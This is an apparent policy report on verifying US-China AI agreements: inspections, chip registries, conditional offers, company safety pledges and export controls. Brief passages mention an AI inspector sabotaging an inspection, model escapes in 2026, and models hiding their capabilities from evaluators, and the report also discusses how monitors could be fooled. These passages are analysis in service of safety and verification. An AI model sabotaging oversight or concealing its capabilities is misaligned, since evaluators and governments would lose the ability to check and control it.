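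Restricting research would slow this erosion, but research is harder to monitor than training. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The rest needed more, and many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers would eventually have to risk detection by running a bigger test. Scher lists 28 possible ways to monitor compliance, including sting operations and having AI review a company's code. Automated researchers would be easier to hide than human ones, but people would object less to having the automated ones closely monitored.

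The 60 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that a project that survives one year is no harder to find in the next. But some projects are hidden better than others. If inspectors found 60 per cent of projects in the first year and never found the rest, a three-year project would escape 40 per cent of the time rather than 6 per cent.

A government could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and training on the chips they had been watching. Washington would know at once, but it would have to respond before the training finished. Chips that needed regular permission to keep working would give it more time. But each government would then worry that the other could shut down its AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

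### Why governments keep inspectors out

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments often refuse inspections that could remove the fear of cheating, because the inspections would reveal too much. An agreement has to let each country catch the other cheating without giving it information that would help it win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no arrangement can do both. For example, Washington might insist on an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation when the most intrusive inspections Beijing could safely allow would give it only a 60 per cent chance.

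In one model, two countries can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing useful except whether each is complying. This is true even if neither trusts the other and cheating would bring large gains. In practice, countries fail to agree because inspectors would also see other secrets.

Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected him personally, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. His enemies could have learned how to reach him from inspections of that office and his palaces. Many American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. American officials could make the same mistake about a Chinese leadership that was sincere about catastrophic risk but kept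 inspectors away from its military data centres.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, and spies could see them under construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and Britain feared that inspections would show how weak its defences were. AI looks more like aircraft because the same chips can serve customers or armed forces. The faster a country can gain from cheating, the closer the monitoring has to be.

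AI data centres also hold secrets unrelated to compliance, such as model weights and customers' data. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the hardware. Washington could adopt that rule now at little cost, before companies build more data centres on military land.

### Can secure hardware keep the secrets?

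Several proposals would let inspectors check a model without seeing it. In the version Harack and colleagues describe, a company's data centre produces a short code for each piece of work, and the company cannot later match that code to different data. The company then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and test them against the rules, and only the result leaves the centre. A sensor used under the 1987 missile treaty similarly showed whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

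AI could do some of the inspecting too. A human who reads a company's code will remember it, whereas engineers can wipe an AI inspector's memory after the inspection. But Scher warns that a company might trick the AI, or that the AI might try to sabotage the inspection. After the escapes of 2026, both governments would want to test such an inspector thoroughly.

These tools could reduce how much sensitive information an inspection of a known data centre reveals. They also shift some of the trust to the hardware, because China and the United States would each have to believe that chips designed by the other had no backdoors. Separate monitoring devices are easier for both countries to vet, since they can be simple and do not need the most advanced manufacturing.

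Secure hardware helps much less with undeclared chips. To find them, inspectors might have to enter factories, ministries and military bases, where transparency conflicts most with security. As the number of chips needed for a dangerous project falls, more buildings could hold one, and inspectors would have to enter more of them. A third party could do the searching and report only violations, but both governments would have to believe that it was honest and free of spies, and American intelligence had agents among the international inspectors in Iraq.

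Koopmanschap and Barten offer a partial solution to this problem. If both countries tracked every new chip from the factory onward, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Starting the registry early makes it more valuable, because every year without one adds chips that inspectors may later have to find.

### Which agreements verification can support now

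Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared purpose and, with some political limits, agreements to share chips or knowledge about AI risks. They thought countries could not yet verify detailed rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, partly because armed forces would not let rivals examine the software. An agreement on human control of weapons would therefore still depend mostly on trust or self-interest.

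MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), seems to contradict them, because its drafters thought it would be technically sufficient if the United States and China adopted it immediately. But when better methods are unavailable, the draft relies on a much cruder one. Countries would gather their chips into monitored facilities and switch off any whose work inspectors could not verify. Confirming that a data centre is off is far easier than confirming that it is running only permitted programs.

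Blunt limits can be verified sooner than precise ones. With inspectors on site, the two countries could verify a temporary shutdown of particular data centres now. They could also start a registry of new chips, agree to declare every data centre above 10 megawatts, and use satellites to check for undeclared ones. This would give reasonable assurance against a secret project that needed tens of thousands of chips in one place for a year or more, but much less against one that had spread a few thousand chips across many buildings.

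Current methods cannot verify compliance with a ban on small experiments, or with a limit on how a government uses a few copies of a model it already has. A cheating government could run those copies on so few chips that their electricity use would fall within the power meters' margin of error.

Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because checking for them required intrusive verification, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. An AI agreement could likewise begin with only the largest training runs, but the smaller runs it left out might soon matter more. Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest AI systems and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

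### The 1988 experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once developed verification methods together before they had agreed on how to enforce a treaty. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over how to verify it delayed ratification. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. The Soviet Union preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, which would keep foreigners away from its test site.

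Private scientists had shown that some cooperation was possible. In September 1987, researchers sent by an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set off three chemical explosions near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. That year, government weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They proposed measuring the same nuclear explosions with both sides' instruments and comparing the results, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

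Scientists from both countries attended the first test, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. After the second, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and it hoped Moscow would now accept routine use of the method (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments then agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Lab-to-Lab*).

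The experiment built on some existing trust. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already signed the missile treaty, and relations were improving for other reasons. The scientists also had a fairly easy problem, since they were measuring an explosion at a known place and time rather than trying to find a secret one.

An AI version could test verification methods for known data centres. Each country would set aside a small cluster of older chips and declare a harmless training run. Visiting engineers would attach their monitors, and the hosts would try to run an extra job undetected. Both sides would learn which monitors worked without having to show each other a frontier model. The AI dialogue that began in September could organise the test.

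If China's concern about catastrophic risk were only instrumental, China might deliberately hide its extra jobs badly, to persuade Washington to rely on monitors that China knew how to fool. American engineers should therefore try every attack they can think of on the same monitors at home before a treaty includes them. They would need to do this even if China were sincere, because a Chinese company or military unit might still try to cheat.

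## Can conditional offers show what China intends?

Washington learns little about China's intentions by watching, because most of what Beijing says and does would make sense whether or not it takes catastrophic risk seriously. Washington can learn more by making a conditional commitment, which is a public promise to take a defined step if China takes a matching one. The offer forces China to choose, and if the terms are right, its answer reveals something about what its leaders would give up.

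A conditional offer needs a trigger, a matching step, a check and a way back. Suppose Washington proposes that both countries hold every training run above a certain size for 30 days while outside evaluators review the developer's safety plan. The trigger is a Chinese order imposing the hold, which Beijing must publish by a fixed date. The matching step is an American order on the same terms. For the check, each country lets the other put monitors in its declared data centres. If the check fails, the way back gives the two governments a week to confer, and the American hold lapses if China can't explain the problem.

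A conditional offer needs a clear trigger, or the two sides would argue about whether China had accepted. It also needs to let America stop keeping its side if China breaks the deal, because Beijing would probably not believe a promise to keep it regardless.

### Osgood, Axelrod and Karnofsky

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for winding down the Cold War called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. As Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes it, one side announces small conciliatory moves in advance and makes them without waiting for the other. If the other side reciprocates, the moves get larger. Osgood wanted the moves to cover different subjects and to carry only as much risk as the opponent's earlier responses justified. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear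 weapons in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not. The partial test ban followed within two months.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity with computer tournaments in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It therefore retaliates immediately when the other player cheats and cooperates again as soon as the cheating stops.

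Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. If 5 per cent of moves are the opposite of what the player intended, the two cooperate only half the time in the long run. If each ignores a third of the defections it sees, they cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. A more forgiving player is easier to exploit, but the risk of mistakes is still a good reason for the week of talks in the example above. An American hold that lapsed at the first alarm could end a deal that both governments were trying to keep.

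Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, explains it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay it until certain protections are in place. His main example is a model that could guide someone without deep expertise through making a biological or chemical weapon. The developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Because tests are imperfect, the protections can start when a model comes close to the capability.

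This rule takes effect when a model has certain capabilities, regardless of what a rival has done, so people who expect the danger next year and people who think it will never come can both agree to it.

| Approach | First step | What prompts the next step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated reciprocation | A small concession, whatever the rival does | The rival's response | The rival may dismiss it as propaganda |
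| Tit for tat | Cooperation | The rival's last move | One mistake can start a long feud |
| If-then commitment | Tests for a dangerous capability | A model that comes close to it | Signing costs little until then |

### When acceptance is informative

An offer distinguishes a leadership that sincerely wants to reduce risk from an instrumental rival if only the sincere leadership would gain more than it gives up by accepting. Suppose the American half of a deal is worth 3 to China in either case, and the cut in catastrophic risk is worth 6 to a sincere leadership and 1 to an instrumental one. A sincere leadership will then accept any sacrifice smaller than 9, and an instrumental one any sacrifice smaller than 4. If Washington asks for a sacrifice of 2, both would accept, so Washington learns nothing. If it asks for a sacrifice of 7, only a sincere leadership would accept.

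A more generous offer can make the test uninformative. If Washington added something China badly wanted, such as looser chip controls, the US half of the deal might be worth 8 to China. An instrumental leadership would then accept any step with a downside of less than 9, including the one with a downside of 7.

The best requests are harder for an insincere government to accept than for a sincere one. Monitors in a data centre, for example, would be a nuisance to any government, but one with a secret project there would also risk exposure. James Fearon drew a related distinction in 1997 between sinking costs, where a government accepts a loss immediately, and tying its hands, where it suffers a loss only if it later breaks its word. Dismantling a cluster of chips is a sunk cost. A public promise by Xi ties his hands, but only to the extent that breaking it would hurt him.

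Washington knows too little about what China would give up by accepting an offer to separate the two hypotheses cleanly, so it has to think in probabilities. Suppose an official starts with a 0.5 probability that China is sincere. She expects 80 per cent of sincere governments and 40 per cent of instrumental ones to accept an undemanding offer, and 60 and 10 per cent to accept a demanding one. Out of 100 governments of each kind, 60 sincere and 10 instrumental ones would accept the demanding offer, so a government that accepts has a 60/70, or 0.86, chance of being sincere. Of those that refuse, 40 are sincere and 90 instrumental, so the chance is 40/130, or 0.31.

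| Offer | Sincere governments that accept | Instrumental governments that accept | Probability of sincerity after acceptance | After refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 80% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Costly | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

She passes 0.75, the point at which a deeper agreement became the best policy in the original comparison, only if China accepts the more demanding offer. But she should expect China to accept that offer only 35 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the less demanding one.

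### Why refusal is weak evidence

China's refusal of the demanding offer would leave the official with a 0.31 probability that China is sincere, because many sincere governments would also refuse it out of fear of inspectors or doubts about Washington. That is still well above 0.125, the point below which racing was the best policy, so a refusal should not change her recommendation.

Three refusals in a row would lower the official's probability that China is serious about catastrophic risk from 0.5 to 0.08 if each were independent evidence, but they usually wouldn't be. If China turned down the first offer because it distrusted American inspectors, it would probably turn down the next two for the same reason, and the official would learn little more from them.

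An official who wants to learn from a refusal should ask for something that a sincere government would almost always grant. If 95 per cent of sincere governments and 40 per cent of instrumental ones would accept, a refusal lowers her estimate of the probability that China is sincere from 0.5 to 0.08. Regular tests of the AI incident channel might be such a request. Washington would therefore benefit from making offers that are easy to accept as well as more demanding ones.

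### The moratorium Reagan did not match

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985 and promised to hold off until the end of the year, or longer if the United States stopped too. He renewed the moratorium several times and resumed testing only after an American test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the moratorium, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026).

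President Reagan's officials had several reasons to refuse Gorbachev's offer of a mutual halt to nuclear testing. Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 but abruptly resumed testing three years later, and they were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev's offer included no means of verification, and he announced it publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. The timing also favoured the Soviet Union, because the United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons and some officials believed the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests beforehand. Reagan told reporters that under a mutual halt America would "not be able to catch up".

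The suspicion was partly right. A Soviet paper from 1986 discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons. But Gorbachev also wanted better relations and successful arms talks, so neither "sincere" nor "instrumental" describes him well. As a signal, the moratorium required fairly little sacrifice at first, if the Soviet Union really had just finished its tests, but it required more each time he renewed it while America went on testing. Bidgood and Revill cite scholars who think this persistence began to weaken Western distrust. The two governments held six meetings of testing experts between July 1986 and July 1987, which helped prepare for the joint experiment of 1988.

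Anyone in Moscow who took Reagan's refusal as proof that he didn't want arms control would also have been wrong, because in December 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

China could now object to an American proposal much as Reagan objected to Gorbachev's. If the United States offered a mutual freeze while its models were ahead, even a sincere Chinese leadership might reply that China would never catch up. The September calls for a coordinated slowdown have the same problem. A limit on dangerous activities, or one that let the country that is behind keep working up to an agreed level, would be a fairer test of sincerity than a freeze at current levels.

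### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched theatre nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He would do this whatever Moscow did, but he invited it to take similar steps. By the end of the next day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bombers were on alert (Koch, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, 2012).

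Gorbachev replied on 5 October, promising to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, take 503 long-range missiles off alert and stop nuclear tests for a year. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to a later paper by Koch. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. It notes that the promises were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them.

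Bush did more to prepare the other side for his announcement than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in Moscow that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. The two men had also known each other for years, and their governments had signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that July.

The exchange nevertheless showed less about intentions than its size suggests. Bush wanted Soviet weapons in safer hands after the failed coup of August 1991, and the US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of its own. The Soviet government was very short of money, and one of its officials estimated that the October measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Many senior Soviet officials doubted the American offer and had to be persuaded. Even a government with no interest in disarmament might have accepted such a deal. Conditional offers can therefore reduce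 a danger without showing much about the other side's motives, and Washington should sometimes settle for that.

Bidgood and Revill suggest that rivals are more likely to match unilateral steps once they have finished modernizing their weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1991. The United States and China are far from that point with AI. Bidgood and Revill also advise governments to discuss an offer privately before announcing it. Trump and Xi could do that at their meeting in Miami in mid-December.

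Offers can come from Beijing too. Tong Zhao, writing in the same study, recommends that governments ask China what would make its proposal for no first use of nuclear weapons credible, rather than dismiss the proposal. Washington could likewise ask whether the rules of China's new AI cooperation organisation would bind Chinese frontier developers, and who would check compliance.

### What Chinese companies have promised

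In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these closely mirror the commitments AI developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul that May. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists promises to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. It lists no promise to stop developing a dangerous model, which the Seoul text includes for extreme cases.

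Few Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments at first. Two more, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the low initial number was not necessarily due to a lack of interest, which is another reason not to read too much into a refusal.

In July 2025, seven months after signing the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed how they had carried them out. These disclosures are better evidence than the promises alone, but the companies were describing their own conduct. The commitments also covered things a careful business might do anyway, and they did not depend on what American companies did. They are a reason to think Chinese developers would accept modest safety rules, but they give Washington very little evidence of what China's leaders would sacrifice.

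The government appears to have mixed motives for supporting this kind of work. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis suggests that Beijing backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while its immediate priority was economic growth.

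### American promises that depend on rivals

American developers have been moving from unconditional promises to conditional ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

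The new policy makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
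- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it may consider pausing in other cases as well.

The second commitment resembles the assurance game, but it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. If there were five, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only 59 per cent of the time. One reckless company, American or Chinese, would release Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence is strong enough, so a rival can't be sure how Anthropic would respond to its restraint.

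OpenAI's clause works in the other direction. In April 2025 the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this drew criticism, and The Decoder adds that the change must not increase overall risk. Karnofsky had suggested that early voluntary commitments could include a similar escape clause for when a rival that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. Such clauses let a careful company avoid falling behind a careless one, but if every company has such a clause, a single careless release gives all of them a reason to lower their standards. A clause like Anthropic's second commitment at least gives competitors something to gain by being careful.

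The change at Anthropic also affects how much anyone should trust later promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. A defender can answer that Anthropic announced the change openly and that a pause by one company might have achieved little. Even if both points are true, Chinese officials deciding whether to rely on an American company's promise would have reason to notice how easily Anthropic changed its own.

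### A treaty that waits for the danger

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the if-then idea to governments. Countries would agree on restrictions now, but these would take effect only if tests showed that a frontier model had crossed a red line. According to the proposal, the rules must be ready in advance because a breakthrough could produce artificial general intelligence within a few months of training. The proposal builds on a policy paper in *Science* by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others.

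A treaty like this could attract a Chinese leadership that doubts superintelligence is coming, since it would expect the restrictions never to apply. China's signature would therefore be weak evidence of its sincerity. That sincerity would be tested when a Chinese model crossed the treaty's threshold and Beijing had to stop work on it. By then, stopping might mean giving up a decisive advantage, and Washington would have very little time to respond if China refused.

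A developer that must stop when its model crosses a threshold also has a strong reason to conclude from the tests that it hasn't, and so does a government that wants its companies to win. Outside evaluators would help, but a model might hide what it can do, and a threshold that looks sensible today may turn out to be in the wrong place.

Negotiators could put some of the treaty's burdens into effect early by requiring each country to admit evaluators, register large clusters of chips and rehearse a shutdown well before any model reached the red line. A government that planned to ignore the treaty would then have to accept inspections for years or reveal its plans by refusing them. A conditional pause could work the same way if both sides first practised stopping a large training run for a few days and restarting it.

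### Can either government keep its word?

Companies such as DeepSeek and Anthropic cannot make promises on behalf of their governments or competitors. Washington could ask Beijing to turn its companies' promises into law. Extending safety requirements to in-house research, which China's current rules exempt, would be a real sacrifice for the government because it would burden companies it wants to succeed. If a Chinese laboratory then broke the law, Beijing's response would reveal more about its intentions than the breach would, because sincere leaders should want to punish the laboratory and repair the controls.

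Washington also has trouble making binding promises. Bush could act quickly in 1991 because such measures need no approval from Congress. Sokov and Potter (2018) recommend this feature for times when formal treaties face resistance. But Bush commanded the armed forces that held the weapons, whereas private companies build frontier AI, and no federal law yet gives the government a general power to halt their training runs. A later president could also cancel this one's promises.

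Beijing's doubts about American promises would make its answers harder to interpret. Suppose these doubts halved the chance that it accepted the costly offer, from 60 to 30 per cent for a sincere government and from 10 to 5 per cent for an instrumental one. Acceptance would still raise the official's estimate of the chance that Beijing is sincere from 0.5 to 0.86, but the overall chance of acceptance would be only 17.5 per cent. Refusal would lower her estimate only to 0.42. Washington can reduce this problem by offering things the president already controls, such as how the armed forces use AI or what American evaluators share, and by keeping each exchange short enough to finish before the next election.

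A patient rival is harder to guard against because it might accept every early request, even those that hurt its interests, to earn trust it could exploit later. Suppose the official's 0.5 for an instrumental China includes 0.1 for a leadership patient enough to pass any test. Even if a sincere China always passed and every other rival failed, her estimate that China is sincere could never rise above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. If the patient share were 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.71, too low for an unverified deep agreement.

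Even a government that only pretends to be careful for five years has to hold back dangerous training runs, admit inspectors and contain its models during that time, which makes Americans safer. But it may gain far more by breaking its word later than it gave up, especially if a short lead in AI could be decisive. Each new step should therefore be small enough that the United States could recover if China broke its word. Good behaviour can justify a larger next step, but Washington should keep the monitors in place.

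## Do chip export controls and talks with China work together?

Access to American chips is probably the most valuable thing the US could offer China in return for safety measures, but Washington has kept chips out of the AI talks. Bessent left chip controls out of his proposal for an AI incident channel. After the May summit in Beijing, the US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed the controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Washington has tightened and loosened the controls several times since 2022, but never in exchange for a safety measure.

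### Four years of controls and reversals

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the restrictions covered civilian buyers because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to the best commercial AI, so military users are hard to single out.

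Companies soon found ways around the first rule, which relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Manufacturers could sell versions with lower or adjustable speeds, and developers could use larger numbers of weaker chips, an approach that CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls inefficient but effective. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules a month later, and a further update added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

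The Trump administration has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, and in January 2026 Washington began reviewing applications case by case. Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

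Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 H200s each, or some 750,000 in all, but Chinese customs blocked most of them. By late August Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. In early November another 600,000 or so were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Both figures can be right only if Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the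 company was no longer shipping these chips to China.

Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this remote access a "path of least resistance" around the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department clear power to regulate it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The department issued its own rule in November, although the bill had not become law.

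The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. That is less than 4 per cent of the 20,000 similar chips in Parshall's example of a very large training run. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a big job among small sites.

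The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials think companies there might divert them to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

### How fewer chips slow a developer

A developer needs chips to train a model, to run it for customers and to test new ideas. Suppose a Chinese company has 15,000 chips. It uses 5,000 to serve customers and 10,000 to train its next model, which takes six months. If it loses half its chips and keeps serving the same customers, it has 2,500 left for training, and the next model takes 24 months. It could finish sooner by turning customers away or training a smaller model. Controls meant mainly to slow training can therefore also reduce use of the company's existing models.

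This example is invented, but Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, reportedly expects something similar. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Business Times, quotes unnamed people as saying that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not achieve.

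Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has already missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chip controls are not the main reason for the delay, but the new rule could push the release back further, into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three times its size or more because of a new design. If so, better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

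People disagree about whether the controls made Chinese AI developers more efficient. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argue that scarcity pushed Chinese researchers to be more efficient, citing DeepSeek's R1 model as an example. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replies that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones and that researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could. He adds that if scarcity made developers stronger, America should welcome heavy safety rules that left its own companies with fewer chips.

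A longer gap between releases does not necessarily make them safer. A developer could use the extra months for testing, but one that is falling behind might skip tests to save time. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

### How much compute is at stake

Alexander quotes projections from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed open sales of advanced chips.

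If America adds 31 units of compute in each case, China adds 1 unit without smuggling, 3.1 with smuggling and about 15.5 with open sales. Smuggled chips therefore make up about two-thirds of China's new compute in the second case. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, as Alexander estimates, America's lead would differ considerably across the three cases.

| Scenario | American additions relative to China's | Lead if the ratio lasted |
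|---|---|---|
| No smuggling or sales | 31 times | 18 to 36 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times | 12 to 24 months |
| Open sales | About 2 times | 4 to 7 months |

The third column overstates how quickly policy can change the lead, because the projections cover only chips added in one year and each country also has chips from earlier years.

In 2026, Washington allowed sales but Beijing stopped most of the chips at the border, a combination that none of these scenarios covered. The Epoch AI count mentioned earlier attributes about 1.12 million frontier chips to China, so letting in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong might increase the Chinese total by more than half. Comparing the chips each country owns also misses those its companies rent abroad. The new rule would therefore widen the American advantage even if China's own stock of chips stayed the same.

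Better enforcement against smuggling looks cheap compared with these effects. According to Alexander, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

### Controls under each hypothesis

If China is an instrumental rival, export controls delay its development of dangerous military and cyber abilities. They also give American companies more time, which they could use to test their own models without falling behind, and give Washington something it could later trade. The value of the delay depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Alexander thinks China will need until the 2030s to solve its chip shortage. That delay would be enormously valuable if superintelligence arrives by 2029, but much less so if progress is slow over 30 years.

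If China is sincere about reducing catastrophic risk, the same controls could do harm. Besides risking a spiral of escalation, they encourage China to build up its own chip industry, and a registry of chips made by TSMC and sold by Nvidia would then cover less of China's compute. Smuggling also makes verification harder, because companies that bought chips illegally have a reason to hide them from inspectors.

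A Chinese leadership that takes catastrophic risk seriously can still be careful with fewer chips. It doesn't need to match America's data centres to require tests before release, isolate models during training or punish companies that break the rules. Export controls could even help if Beijing wants restraint but can't enforce it, because a Chinese laboratory that ignored its own government would still be short of compute.

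Whether an official should keep chip export controls could depend on how they affect talks with China. Suppose the controls add 12 points to the score of American policy if China is an instrumental rival and subtract 6 if it is sincere. An official who is 40 per cent confident that China is sincere expects a net gain of 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 6, or 4.8 points, and should keep the controls unless her confidence rises above 67 per cent. But if the controls also prevent a deal that a sincere China would have signed, the loss might be 20 points rather than 6, and she would then expect to lose 0.8 points by keeping them.

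### Do controls make talks pointless?

Many Chinese commentators say that controls leave the two governments little to talk about. To them, if Washington is trying to keep Chinese companies short of chips, a safety agreement looks like another way to slow those companies down. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted before the September summit that it would produce only "toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times (2026). He said the United States would not compromise on what China truly cared about, including access to technology and looser export controls. He saw the talks as a tactic ahead of the American midterm elections and thought Washington wanted global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

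In a July commentary, *Global Times* argued that Washington no longer expected to defeat China decisively and was trying to prolong its advantage. If Chinese officials believe this, they have a reason to delay a deal, because signing one while China is behind might lock in its disadvantage.

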